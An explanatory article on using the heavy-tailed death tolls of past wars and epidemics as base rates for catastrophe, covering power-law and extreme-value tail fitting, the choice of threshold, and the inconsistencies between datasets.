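# Heavy-tailed death tolls of wars, epidemics and disasters as base rates for catastrophe

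## How a record of past deaths becomes a probability of catastrophe

A base rate for catastrophe is an estimate of how often events of a given kind and size have occurred, which forecasters use as a starting point for predicting future ones. They derive it from records of deaths in past wars, epidemics, natural disasters and accidents. A handful of these events account for most of the recorded deaths, so the main task is to estimate how likely such rare, enormous events are.

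Interstate wars vary so much in size that the average is a poor guide to them. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) draws on the Correlates of War, a widely used academic dataset that counts battle deaths but not civilian deaths. It lists 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16,634,907, roughly 2,100 times as many. The Second World War alone adds about 175,000 battle deaths to the average per war, more than twenty times the median. Human heights vary far less. According to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the tallest adult on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest.

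Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, worked on the problem in the 1940s. According to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), he concluded from the wars of 1820 to 1945 that new wars begin at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a simple curve called a power law. Any base rate of this kind needs the same two parts, an estimate of how often events occur and an estimate of how large they are.

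### Event rate and severity

The event rate, λ, is the average number of events per year that are large enough to be listed. Severity, X, is the number of deaths in one event, and the severity distribution gives the chance of each possible toll. Its most useful form is the exceedance probability, P(X ≥ x), the chance that an event kills at least x people.

Suppose that events arrive independently and at a constant average rate (statisticians call this a Poisson process), and that an event's size has no bearing on when it comes. Events of size x or more then arrive at the lower rate λ·P(X ≥ x). Cut a period of T years into n short slices. The chance that one slice contains no such event is about 1 − λT·P(X ≥ x)/n. The chance that every slice is free of one is that number to the power n, which approaches exp(−λT·P(X ≥ x)) as the slices shrink. So the chance of at least one event of size x or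 more in T years is

1 − exp(−λT·P(X ≥ x)).

If a country averages four deadly floods a year, and one in 400 of them kills 10,000 people or more, floods that large occur at a rate of 4 × 1/400 = 0.01 a year. Their return period, the average time between events of at least that size, is 100 years. The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%, over 30 years. Over a century it is 63% rather than 100%, because some centuries have two or three such floods and others have none.

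The risk of a catastrophe depends only on the rate of events multiplied by the probability that an event exceeds a given death toll. If floods became half as frequent while the share killing more than 10,000 people doubled, a chart of floods per year would show a big improvement, but the risk of a flood that large would be unchanged.

Clauset's calculation for wars combines the same two parts. It gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, and a return period of about 161 years. (Put 161 years straight into the formula and the answer is 46%. The difference probably comes from averaging: Clauset fitted the model to many resampled versions of the record, and the average of the resulting chances is a little lower than the chance at the average rate.)

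### The power-law tail

The event rate is usually easier to estimate than the severity distribution, since even a short record contains enough events to count. But the record may contain only one extreme event, or none, so a forecaster has to assume a shape for the far end of the severity distribution. Richardson chose a power law, and much of the later argument is about whether that was the right choice.

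A distribution has a power-law tail if, above some threshold u, the exceedance probability is proportional to size to the power of minus α. Among events that pass the threshold,

P(X ≥ x) = (x/u)^−α.

α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The curve can have any shape below u, and analysts exclude events smaller than u when they estimate α. Newman shows that a power law is the only distribution that looks the same at every scale, so going from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 reduces the probability by the same factor as going from 1 million to 10 million.

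That factor depends entirely on α. The table gives the probability of exceeding a larger size as a fraction of the probability of exceeding the starting size.

| Tail exponent α | 10 times larger | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | finite | infinite |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | infinite | infinite |
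| 0.5 | about 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 32 | infinite | infinite |

These differences are hard to see in typical events. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the median event kills about 1,400 people if α is 2, 2,000 if α is 1, and 4,000 if α is 0.5. Someone who lived through a dozen such events might not notice which value of α applied. Yet the chance that the next event kills at least a million people is one in a million if α is 2 and about one in 32 if α is 0.5.

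The mean and variance are examples of moments, which are averages of a quantity and of its powers. For a power-law tail, the average of X to the power m is finite only if m is smaller than α, so the mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2. Even when the mean is infinite, any actual list of events has a finite death toll and a finite average. But that average keeps jumping as new record events arrive, however much data is collected.

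The largest of n events should be roughly the size that one event in n exceeds, which is n^(1/α) times the threshold. With ten times as many events, the largest will typically be about three times bigger if α is 2, and a hundred times bigger if α is 0.5. When α is that low, the worst event so far is a very poor guide to the worst event possible.

### Which exponent a paper prints

Papers differ in which exponent they report, and a reader who confuses them can reverse the conclusion. Newman and Clauset report the exponent of the probability density, the curve whose area between two sizes gives the chance of an event in that range. The exponent α, which describes the chance of an event of size x or larger, is lower by one. Clauset's figure for interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths is 1.53, so α is 0.53 and the mean is infinite. A reader who took 1.53 as α would wrongly conclude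 that the mean is finite.

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) and *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) use the exceedance exponent, which needs no conversion. Studies based on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest observations, often report ξ instead, the shape parameter of the generalized Pareto distribution. The theory uses this distribution to model the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold. For a power-law tail, ξ equals 1/α, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Clauset's wars have a ξ of about 1.9.

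The unit of severity needs the same care. Newman's table also gives an exponent of 1.80 for wars, which converts to an α of 0.80. But Newman measures a war by battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the countries that fought it. By that measure, the worst war from 1816 to 1980 was the 1932–35 war between Paraguay and Bolivia, ahead of both world wars.

### Exponential, lognormal and power-law tails

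Besides a power law, the distribution of death tolls could have an exponential or lognormal tail. In an exponential tail, the probability of exceeding a given toll falls by the same fraction with each fixed increase in deaths, so it shrinks very quickly. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a normal bell curve, has a much longer tail, though its mean is always finite.

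Three invented distributions give the same probability for a moderately bad event: a 1 in 10 chance that the toll is 10,000 or more. The first is a power law with an α of 1 that starts at 1,000 deaths, the second is a lognormal with a median of 1,000, and the third is an exponential. The chance of 100,000 deaths or more is 1 in 100 under the power law, about 1 in 190 under the lognormal, and 1 in 10 billion under the exponential. For a million deaths or more, it is 1 in 1,000 under the power law, about 1 in 17,000 under the lognormal, and effectively zero under the exponential.

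So the exponential is easy to rule out, but choosing between the power law and the lognormal is hard at the sizes where the choice starts to matter. Corral describes the lognormal as a sort of power law whose exponent rises very slowly with size. In Newman's example, the product of 100 random numbers that each vary up or down by a factor of about 2.7 follows a lognormal that looks like a power law over more than four orders of magnitude. Many datasets of deaths cover no more than that. The review *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that recent work has questioned how common power laws are and has called for better statistical tests.

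Writers use the terms "heavy-tailed" and "fat-tailed" differently. In Corral's usage, which is the standard mathematical one, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its exceedance probability falls more slowly than any exponential. It is fat-tailed only if it also approaches a power law for very large sizes. The lognormal is heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed. Taleb avoids the term "heavy tails" and uses "fat tails" a little more loosely, for power laws and for any distribution extreme enough to be hard to distinguish from one.

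Lognormals and power laws are both subexponential, which means that if two events together kill an extreme number of people, one of them almost certainly caused nearly all the deaths. Taleb shows that the same holds for any fixed number of events.

### Why multiplication makes heavy tails

The sum of many independent random amounts tends towards a bell curve, because high and low values offset each other. Deaths in an epidemic or a war grow by multiplication instead, because each infected person infects several more and each year's fighting scales up or down from the year before. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so when many random factors are multiplied, the logarithm of the product tends towards a bell curve and the product itself towards a lognormal distribution.

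Multiplication alone does not produce a true power law, as both Newman and *Fat Tails and Black Swans* (2021) point out, but adding a random stopping time can produce one. Suppose an outbreak starts from one case and grows at a steady rate g, with a constant chance s of ending at every moment. It takes a time of ln(x)/g to reach size x. The chance of lasting that long is exp(−s·ln(x)/g), which equals x^−(s/g). This is a power law with α = s/g, so α is below 1 whenever g is greater than s. For example, an outbreak that grows at 10% a day and has a 5% daily chance of ending gives an α of about 0.5.

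Beare and Toda (2020), in *On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19 cases*, tested a version of this mechanism on the 2,121 US counties that had at least one confirmed case by the end of March 2020. Cases grew by about 18% a day on average, and the growth rate did not depend on how many cases a county already had. From the growth rates and the time since each county's first case, Beare and Toda predicted an α of 0.936. A direct fit to the counties with the most cases gave 0.930, with a standard error of 0.081. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it covers only cases, not deaths, and only counties within one epidemic during its first weeks, before immunity or caution had slowed it much.

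For wars the evidence is more indirect. Clauset and colleagues used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to measure how much fighting intensifies or subsides from one year to the next. Each additional year of a conflict carried about a 10% risk that its intensity would roughly double and a 1% risk that it would rise tenfold or more. Simulations with escalation matched the range of war sizes in the record well, for both civil and interstate wars, while simulations that kept each war at its first-year intensity failed to reproduce it. Too few interstate wars had yearly figures to build a separate model, so the team used the escalation factors of civil wars, made the starting size 20 times larger and, in the best-fitting version, let the fighting escalate twice as fast. The results show that escalation is enough to produce very large wars, but not whether the historical ones grew in just this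 way. The yearly escalation factors also have power-law tails, so part of the heavy tail in the simulated war sizes comes from the model's inputs.

### What a forecaster has to assume

A forecaster wants to estimate the probability of an event that is rare or absent in the record, such as the chance per decade that an epidemic kills more than 50 million people. Counting past events gives zero for anything that has not happened yet. A better estimate comes from fitting a distribution to past death tolls and extending it beyond the largest toll on record. This gives the probability that any one event is that deadly, which can be combined with the rate of events to get a chance per decade or century. The method relies on two large assumptions.

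One assumption is that the events are comparable, so that we can learn about the largest from the small and medium-sized ones. Some scholars of war reject this. In a University of Oslo blog post, a statistician describes their view that every war has its own weapons, institutions and history, and that historians and political scientists should explain each one without looking too hard for a common curve. The statistician sympathises but fits the curves anyway, because a model can capture a pattern without explaining every point. That seems right for wars within the range of past experience, but much shakier for a nuclear exchange, where nobody knows whether the processes that produced the old pattern would still apply.

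The other assumption is that the process is stationary, meaning that neither the event rate nor the severity distribution changes over time. Both parts are open to doubt. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, which would make conflicts cluster more than they would at a constant rate. The Oslo post finds signs that the largest wars became less severe after 1965. For epidemics, by contrast, *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) argues that growing global travel makes extreme outbreaks more likely than the historical distribution implies. Despite these doubts, the fitted curve can still be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if the coming century resembled the ones in the data.

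## What the historical records count and what they miss

Fitting a curve to past death tolls requires a list of events with a death toll for each. Reasonable people choose different events and assign different tolls, and for the largest wars these differences are enough to change a base rate threefold.

### Which deaths count

Correlates of War puts the death toll of the Second World War at 16.6 million. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), which lists 565 conflicts since the year 1, puts it at about 73 million. The figures differ because Cirillo and Taleb include civilians, whom Correlates of War leaves out. For some events, they also include deaths from famine.

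Datasets define "battle deaths" differently. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) includes civilians who died in the fighting, unlike Correlates of War. *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat*, the article behind a PRIO dataset, separates battle deaths from combatant deaths and war deaths. War deaths also include people who died of causes such as disease and displacement, and they are much harder to estimate.

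No fixed multiplier converts a war's battle deaths into its total deaths. Total deaths were about four times battle deaths in the Second World War, but more than a hundred times battle deaths in the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in 19th-century China. For the rebellion, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, cite roughly 100,000 soldiers killed in action and total deaths in the tens of millions. It was one of the worst catastrophes in history by total deaths, but would rank somewhere around fifteenth among conventional wars since 1800 by battle deaths.

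Battle deaths also don't measure old and new wars consistently. Disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every US war before the Second World War, so a count of battle deaths leaves out most of the American military dead of the 19th century. Better medicine lowers the count for modern wars, because soldiers survive wounds that would once have killed them. A modern war may therefore stay below the 1,000 battle deaths that Correlates of War requires, even if the same fighting in 1850 would have passed that threshold.

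Some lists mix the different kinds of count. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) warns that the Expanded War Dataset, a list of 570 civil and interstate wars, does this. He has to assume that no toll is off by more than a factor of about three.

### Where one event ends

Historians use the name "Mongol conquests" for campaigns that ran through the 13th and 14th centuries, and "Hundred Years' War" for fighting between 1337 and 1453. A hypothetical conquest that killed 30 million people in ten campaigns of 3 million each could be recorded as one war or as ten. Recording it as one adds one to the number of wars that killed more than 10 million. Splitting it into ten adds ten wars that killed more than a million but none that killed more than 10 million, so the event rate is higher and the largest event is much smaller, even though the total death toll is the same.

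Cirillo and Taleb consider splitting any conflict longer than 25 years, which would divide an 80-year war into three, but they ask why the limit should be 25 years rather than 17. They give no answer, and it is hard to see what would justify a particular limit. They also point out that umbrella names, which group several conflicts under one label, are more common for antiquity and the Middle Ages, so a list that counts each name as one event can make the distant past look more severe than it was.

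Records of epidemics are also inconsistent about what counts as one event. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 that each killed at least 1,000 people. It counts cholera between 1816 and 1923 as six pandemics, the worst with a million deaths, but the plague pandemic of 1855 to 1960 as one event with 18.5 million. The 1853 cholera outbreak in Copenhagen has its own entry, although it occurred during the third cholera pandemic.

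### How many died in the An Lushan rebellion

The An Lushan rebellion was a civil war in Tang China from 755 to 763. Cirillo and Taleb give three death tolls for it: 8, 13 and 36 million. The highest would be about 15% of the world's population at the time. According to The China Project's *The end of China's golden age*, the psychologist Steven Pinker relied on that figure when he called the rebellion the greatest calamity in human history.

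The figure is weak because it depends on census records. Officials counted people to tax them, and they counted far fewer after the rebellion than before. Many of the missing people had died, but others may have gone uncounted because the state had also lost surveyors and tax collectors. Cirillo and Taleb use 13 million as their middle estimate and add that the true toll could be a tenth of that.

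An error like this matters a great deal for a ranking of the worst events but much less for a fitted tail. When Cirillo and Taleb drew a random toll for each conflict between its lowest and highest estimates, their tail exponent hardly changed. But they drew each toll independently. If chroniclers tended to exaggerate big massacres more than small ones, the largest tolls would all be too high, and random draws within the reported ranges might not reveal it. For epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb varied each toll by up to 20% either way, far less than the real uncertainty. Their own range for the 1918 flu is 17 million to 100 million.

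Records of recent wars are better but still imprecise. Our World in Data (2023) finds that the main sources make it easy to tell deadly years from peaceful ones, but their figures for how deadly a year was often differ. One of those sources is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose coders add up the most reliable reports and reject totals they cannot verify independently. This keeps out propaganda but also tends to make the totals too low. *The underreported death toll of wars*, which combines a survey of UCDP's coders with a statistical model, concludes that the program tends to underestimate deaths and that its published low and high estimates do not capture the full uncertainty.

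### Events that nobody listed

Corral noticed that the list of 72 epidemics contains only one event, the Black Death, between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and an outbreak of sweating sickness in England in 1485. By comparison, it has roughly three epidemics per century between 500 and 750, and about one every two years after 2000. Small epidemics are especially scarce in the first half of the list, which runs to 1813 and includes only two of the 17 epidemics that killed fewer than 10,000 people. Corral attributes most of this to missing records rather than to real changes in disease.

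Cirillo and Taleb tried to allow for missing epidemics with the jackknife. They deleted between one and seven epidemics at random, re-estimated the tail, and repeated this 10,000 times. The tail stayed extremely heavy. Corral objects that resampling cannot correct a bias already in the data, and this seems clearly right. Suppose that half of all medieval epidemics with 100,000 deaths went unrecorded, while every epidemic with 10 million deaths was recorded. The original list would then have too few medium-sized events compared with giant ones, which makes the tail look heavier than it is, and the shortened lists would on average have the same bias. The jackknife can show how much the estimate depends on the recorded events, but not how much the missing ones would change it.

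Using only the years with better records partly addresses this problem. Corral also analysed the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, which occurred at a steadier rate of about one per decade. But this restriction excludes the Black Death, the largest epidemic on record.

The list of 565 conflicts is just as uneven, since 504 of them come after 1500, about one a year, compared with one every 25 years before then. Cirillo and Taleb accept that many early wars are missing, including all those in the Americas before Europeans arrived. They argue that few of the missing wars would rank in the top 10% or 20% by size, because historians of Europe, Asia and Africa would hardly overlook a war with a million dead. That is plausible, but they fit the tail of their distribution to every conflict with more than 25,000 deaths, which is 59% of the list, and historians seem much more likely to have lost track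 of wars with 30,000 or 50,000 dead.

Inclusion rules, as well as lost records, can leave gaps. Clauset describes the coverage of the Correlates of War interstate data as comprehensive, but Spagat and colleagues strongly disagree. For the 19th and early 20th centuries, the dataset includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. As a result, it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none involving China before 1884. It also omits the Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars, although Correlates of War lists civil wars separately.

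Spagat and colleagues prefer Project Mars, a dataset by Jason Lyall. *The Mars Definition of Conventional War* requires both sides to field uniformed armies that fight each other directly along recognisable front lines, but neither side needs diplomatic recognition. Project Mars therefore excludes purely guerrilla wars, but it still lists 252 wars, compared with 95 in the Correlates of War interstate list. Relative to world population, Correlates of War records slightly fewer battle deaths per year in the 19th century than after 1950, while Project Mars records more than twice as many in the 19th century as after 1950.

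### Dividing by world population

To compare death tolls from different eras, Cirillo and Taleb multiply each toll by the world population in 2015 and divide it by the world population at the time. The world had about 240 million people when An Lushan rebelled and 7.2 billion in 2015, so the rebellion's toll is multiplied by about 30. The toll of the Second World War is multiplied by about 3.

| Event | Estimate | Deaths | Share of world population | Scaled to 2015 |
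|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Lushan rebellion | low | 8 million | 3.3% | 240 million |
| | middle | 13 million | 5.4% | 389 million |
| | high | 36 million | 15.0% | 1,078 million |
| Second World War | low | 48 million | 2.1% | 151 million |
| | middle | 73 million | 3.2% | 228 million |
| | high | 85 million | 3.7% | 265 million |

The Second World War killed more people than the An Lushan rebellion, whichever estimates one uses. After scaling, the rebellion's toll is larger on the middle estimates, but scaling also multiplies any error in that toll by 30. If the rebellion actually killed 1.3 million people, its scaled toll is 39 million, far below the war's.

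Scaling also changes the base rates. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, conflicts with more than 50 million deaths are on average about 346 years apart in raw numbers and 104 years apart after scaling.

*Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature* defends Pinker's use of the proportion of people killed rather than the number. A larger population contains more potential murderers and despots, so if the number of victims stays the same while the population grows, something must have improved. Pinker also thinks that raw counts lead to moral absurdities. By that measure, halving the population without changing the murder rate would be better than cutting the rate by a third, and every birth would be an evil, since any child might become a victim. On this view, we should ask what chance a person living in an era had of dying violently.

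Clauset objects to scaling death tolls by world population because it assumes that everyone contributes equally to violence everywhere, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Population has grown so fast over the past 200 years that scaling nearly always produces an apparent decline in war, even if wars have not changed in absolute terms. Cirillo and Taleb also worry that scaling inflates old conflicts, but say they report scaled figures for comparability.

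Corral questions scaling death tolls by world population. The Plague of Athens killed about 88,000 people, and scaling turns this into 13.4 million, although almost nobody outside the region was at risk. (That calculation also assumes a world population of 50 million in 429 BC, which looks far too low, since modern estimates give China alone about 44 million.) Pinker uses world population for practical reasons, because estimates for small places in the distant past are less reliable and a free choice between city, country and continent would make the results too easy to manipulate. Corral's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that even with the right population, tolls may not grow in proportion to it. In simple models of spreading processes, they do not.

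Pinker is convincing about how to judge the danger that an ordinary person faced in a given century, but a forecaster of death tolls needs to know whether wars kill twice as many people when the world's population is twice as large. Clauset finds little evidence that they do. In Richardson's theoretical model, the number of wars rises with world population to the power of 0.57, so doubling the population would lead to about 48% more wars, but Spagat and colleagues note that he observed a slight fall. Until someone establishes how tolls depend on population, the safest course is to report both raw and population-scaled figures, as Spagat and colleagues do. This matters most in the dispute over whether war has declined, where the two sets of figures can support different conclusions.

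### Deaths per event and deaths per year

Correlates of War gives one total for each war, whereas UCDP records deaths by conflict and by year. The same events can rank very differently by total deaths than by deaths per year. In the list of 72 epidemics, HIV/AIDS has 30 million deaths, about half as many as the 1918 flu. Per year, the flu was about 65 times deadlier than HIV/AIDS, because it lasted three years, while the HIV/AIDS deaths are spread over a century in the list.

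Deaths per year combine how often events happen with how severe they are, so a decade with few deaths could have had fewer wars or smaller ones. The years of a war are also not independent, since 1942 was terrible largely because the war of 1941 was still going on. Treating each year as a separate draw from a distribution therefore overstates the amount of evidence. Whole events are the better unit for fitting a severity distribution, even though they are hard to define.

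Death totals over long periods don't depend on how events are grouped, because a century's deaths are the same whether the Mongol conquests count as one war or thirty. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, calculated deaths from major atrocities per person per year for each century since the 5th century BC. In its estimates, the rates for the 13th and 17th centuries were at least as high as the rate for the 20th. But nearly all of the 13th-century toll comes from estimates for the Mongol conquests, so that century's rate is only as reliable as those estimates.

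The table compares the main datasets. In the first three rows, "battle deaths" means only soldiers' deaths, though van Weezel's warning about mixed counts applies to the third row.

| Dataset | Period | Number of events | Minimum size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War interstate wars, as used by Clauset | 1823–2003 | 95 | 1,000 | battle deaths per war |
| Project Mars, as used by Spagat and colleagues | 1800–2011 | 252 | 500 | battle deaths per war |
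| Expanded War Dataset, as used by van Weezel | 1816–2007 | 570 | 1,000 | battle deaths per war |
| PRIO battle deaths | 1946–2008 | entries by conflict and year | 25 a year | soldiers and civilians killed in combat |
| UCDP battle-related deaths | 1989 onwards | entries by conflict and year | 25 a year | soldiers and civilians killed in combat |
| Conflicts listed by Cirillo and Taleb | 1–2015 | 565 | 3,000 | soldiers and civilians, sometimes with famine |
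| Epidemics listed by Cirillo and Taleb | 429 BC–2020 | 72 | 1,000 | estimated deaths from the disease |

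## How a tail is estimated from few and uncertain events

When a forecaster extends a curve past the largest recorded events, the choice of curve can affect the estimate as much as the data do. Extreme value theory narrows the choice by showing that the far tails of very different distributions come to resemble a single family of curves.

### Block maxima and exceedances

The older of the theory's two methods divides a record into blocks of equal length, such as decades, and keeps only the deadliest event in each. If the maxima of longer and longer blocks, suitably rescaled, settle down to any fixed distribution, it must be the generalized extreme value distribution:

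P(M ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − η)/τ]^(−1/ξ)).

M is the highest death toll in a block, η and τ set the location and spread of the curve, and ξ is the shape parameter. The term after the minus sign is the expected number of events above x in one block, so the equation is again the Poisson formula for the chance of no such events. The method wastes data because a century split into decades yields only ten maxima, and the analyst drops the second-deadliest war of a violent decade but keeps the deadliest war of a quiet one, even if that war was much smaller.

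Statisticians developed the other method in the 1970s. It keeps every event above a high threshold u and models the excess, X − u, which is the number of deaths beyond the threshold. Its basis is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Under mild conditions, as u rises towards the largest possible toll,

P((X − u)/σ > y, given that X > u) → (1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ),

where the scale σ depends on u. The right-hand side is the generalized Pareto distribution, and at ξ = 0 it becomes the exponential exp(−y). A positive ξ means a power-law tail with α = 1/ξ, and a negative ξ means that the toll has a finite maximum. The power law of the earlier sections, exact from the threshold upwards, is the special case σ = ξu.

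In practice, an analyst treats the limit as if it already held above some chosen u. If n of the N recorded events exceed u, then

P(X ≥ x) ≈ (n/N)·[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

The formula also works for x far beyond the largest event on record, which is its whole appeal and its main danger.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes a limit and gives no threshold above which the approximation is good. For some distributions, the approximation improves extremely slowly as the threshold rises. The excesses of a normal distribution tend towards an exponential, with ξ = 0, but Belzile and Davison (2026) point out in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that fits to normal data give a negative ξ at any practical threshold.

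A lognormal can lead to the opposite error. Its limit is also ξ = 0, but at the sizes found in most records it resembles a power law. The invented lognormal from the first section, for example, has a median of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of 10,000 or more. Its slope matches that of a power law with an α of about 1.0 at 10,000 deaths, 1.6 at 100,000 and 2.3 at a million. An analyst with data only up to 100,000 deaths would find a positive ξ and might mistake it for the limit.

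The theorem also limits the absolute error of the approximation, not the relative error. If a fitted curve gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the two differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the fit overstates the risk a hundredfold. The theorem further assumes the severity distribution is stationary.

### Fitting a power law step by step

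Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) set out the most popular recipe for fitting a power-law tail in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. (They print α + 1, so the exponents here are lower than theirs by one.)

The recipe estimates α by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the recorded tolls most probable. Above the threshold, the probability density of a toll x is (α/u)(x/u)^−(α+1). Multiplying the densities of all n events and taking the logarithm gives n·ln α − α·Σ ln(xᵢ/u), plus terms that do not involve α. This expression is largest when

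α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u).

So the estimate of α is one divided by the average logarithm of the ratio of each event's size to the threshold. The Hill estimator, which many papers use, is the same calculation with one of the recorded events as the threshold. Papers usually report its reciprocal, as an estimate of ξ. The curvature of the likelihood around its peak gives the standard error, α/√n.

The full procedure has five steps:

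1. Take each recorded toll in turn as a candidate threshold, and estimate α from the events at or above it.
2. For each candidate, measure the largest vertical gap between the fitted exceedance curve and the observed one (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). Keep the threshold with the smallest gap.
3. Calculate the standard error α/√n, counting only events above the chosen threshold.
4. Simulate a few thousand records of the same length. Each simulated event comes from the fitted power law with probability n/N, and otherwise is a random pick from the recorded events below the threshold. Refit every simulated record from scratch, including its threshold. The p-value is the share of simulated records that lie further from their own fitted curves than the real record lies from its curve. Reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.
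5. Compare the likelihood of the tail data under the power law and under a lognormal, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

Before adopting this recipe, researchers drew a histogram on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line to it. Clauset and colleagues tested line fitting and maximum likelihood on 10,000 simulated values whose true α was 1.5. Maximum likelihood gave 1.50, while line fitting gave 0.39 or 0.19, depending on the width of the bins, and its calculated errors did not reveal the problem.

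### Ten invented death tolls

An estimate of the tail can depend heavily on one event. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 deaths and ten events exceed it.

| Deaths | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,500 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(deaths/1,000) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.79 | 2.71 | 5.30 |

The logarithms add up to 13.74, so α is 10/13.74 = 0.73, with a standard error of 0.73/√10 = 0.23. On this estimate the mean is infinite, and about 1 in 150 events above the threshold kills a million people or more.

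Without the largest event, the logarithms add up to 8.45, so α is 9/8.45 = 1.07, with a standard error of 0.36. This implies a finite mean, and the chance of a million deaths drops to about 1 in 1,600. The largest event is valid data, and an analyst should keep it. But someone who compiled the list a year before it happened would have estimated the risk to be ten times lower.

Errors in the toll itself matter much less, because the formula uses logarithms. If the largest event had really killed 400,000 people, α would fall only from 0.73 to 0.69.

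Even 0.23 is too small a standard error for ten events. Clauset and colleagues show that, when the threshold is known, the estimate of α is on average n/(n − 1) times the true value. With ten events it is therefore 11% too high on average, which makes the tail look thinner than it is, and its standard error is about a quarter larger than α/√n. An exact 95% confidence interval for α from the ten tolls runs from 0.35 to 1.24, and the corresponding chances of a million deaths run from 1 in 11 to 1 in 5,400. Clauset and colleagues recommend at least 50 events above the threshold as a rule of thumb.

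A generalized Pareto fit is even less precise because it also estimates σ and allows ξ to be zero or negative. Its standard error for ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, compared with ξ/√n for the Hill estimator. Cirillo and Taleb fitted this distribution to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, after a transformation that accounts for the size of the world population. They found a ξ of 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, which they take as support for an apparently infinite mean, since that requires a ξ of at least 1. But the usual 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.6, so this fit alone does not rule out a finite mean.

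### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too low biases the estimate of α by including events that don't follow the tail curve, and one that is too high makes it imprecise by leaving few events. Suppose a record holds 1,000 events from the invented lognormal, and an analyst who doesn't know this fits a power law above three different thresholds. The table gives the typical results.

| Threshold | Events above it | Estimated α | Standard error | Implied chance that an event kills a million or more |
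|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 1 in 250 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.18 | 0.12 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 1.76 | 0.79 | 1 in 11,000 |

The true chance is about 1 in 17,000. The lowest threshold gives the smallest standard error but by far the worst forecast, nearly 70 times too high. The standard error, α/√n, doesn't reflect this bias because it measures only sampling error and is calculated on the assumption that the power law holds. The highest threshold removes most of the bias, but an estimate from only five events has a very large sampling error.

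Block maxima involve the same trade-off, as *Robust and efficient estimation for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution* (2025) explains. Longer blocks bring the distribution of the maxima closer to its theoretical limit but leave fewer maxima. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) notes that with little data, there may be no block size or threshold that keeps both errors small, and uses worst-case distributions instead.

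The threshold rule in the Clauset recipe has drawn criticism for discarding too much data. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, tested it on data from an exact power law, where the best choice is to keep every observation. The rule discarded more than a quarter of the data in about a quarter of cases, and more than half in 8% of cases. The typical error in α was 37% larger than with all the data. Nominal 95% confidence intervals missed the true value more than 8% of the time, because the standard error formula α/√n does not account for the randomness in the choice of threshold.

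Those losses are tolerable next to the errors in the table. A more serious problem for forecasting catastrophes is that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance depends mostly on events just above the threshold, where most of the data lie, and is insensitive to the extreme end of the tail, as Clauset and colleagues acknowledge. They tried a measure that gives the extremes more weight, but it set thresholds at least ten times too high. In a test they designed to be hard, they also found that it took about 1,000 events in the tail to locate the threshold well. No record of wars or epidemics has close to that many. Corral prefers to use the lowest threshold at which the power law passes a goodness-of-fit test with a p-value above 0.20.

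Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and found none that was best in every case. They applied most of them to 3,311 daily rainfall totals from summers in Padua between 1878 and 2016 to estimate the daily total that should be exceeded once in 100 years. The 14 methods based on the generalized Pareto distribution gave between 108 and 125 mm. The 21 methods based mostly on Hill's estimator gave between 48 and 348 mm, and the Clauset rule gave 146 mm. Hill's estimator assumes a power law, and the tail of the rainfall data is too light for that assumption to give reliable estimates.

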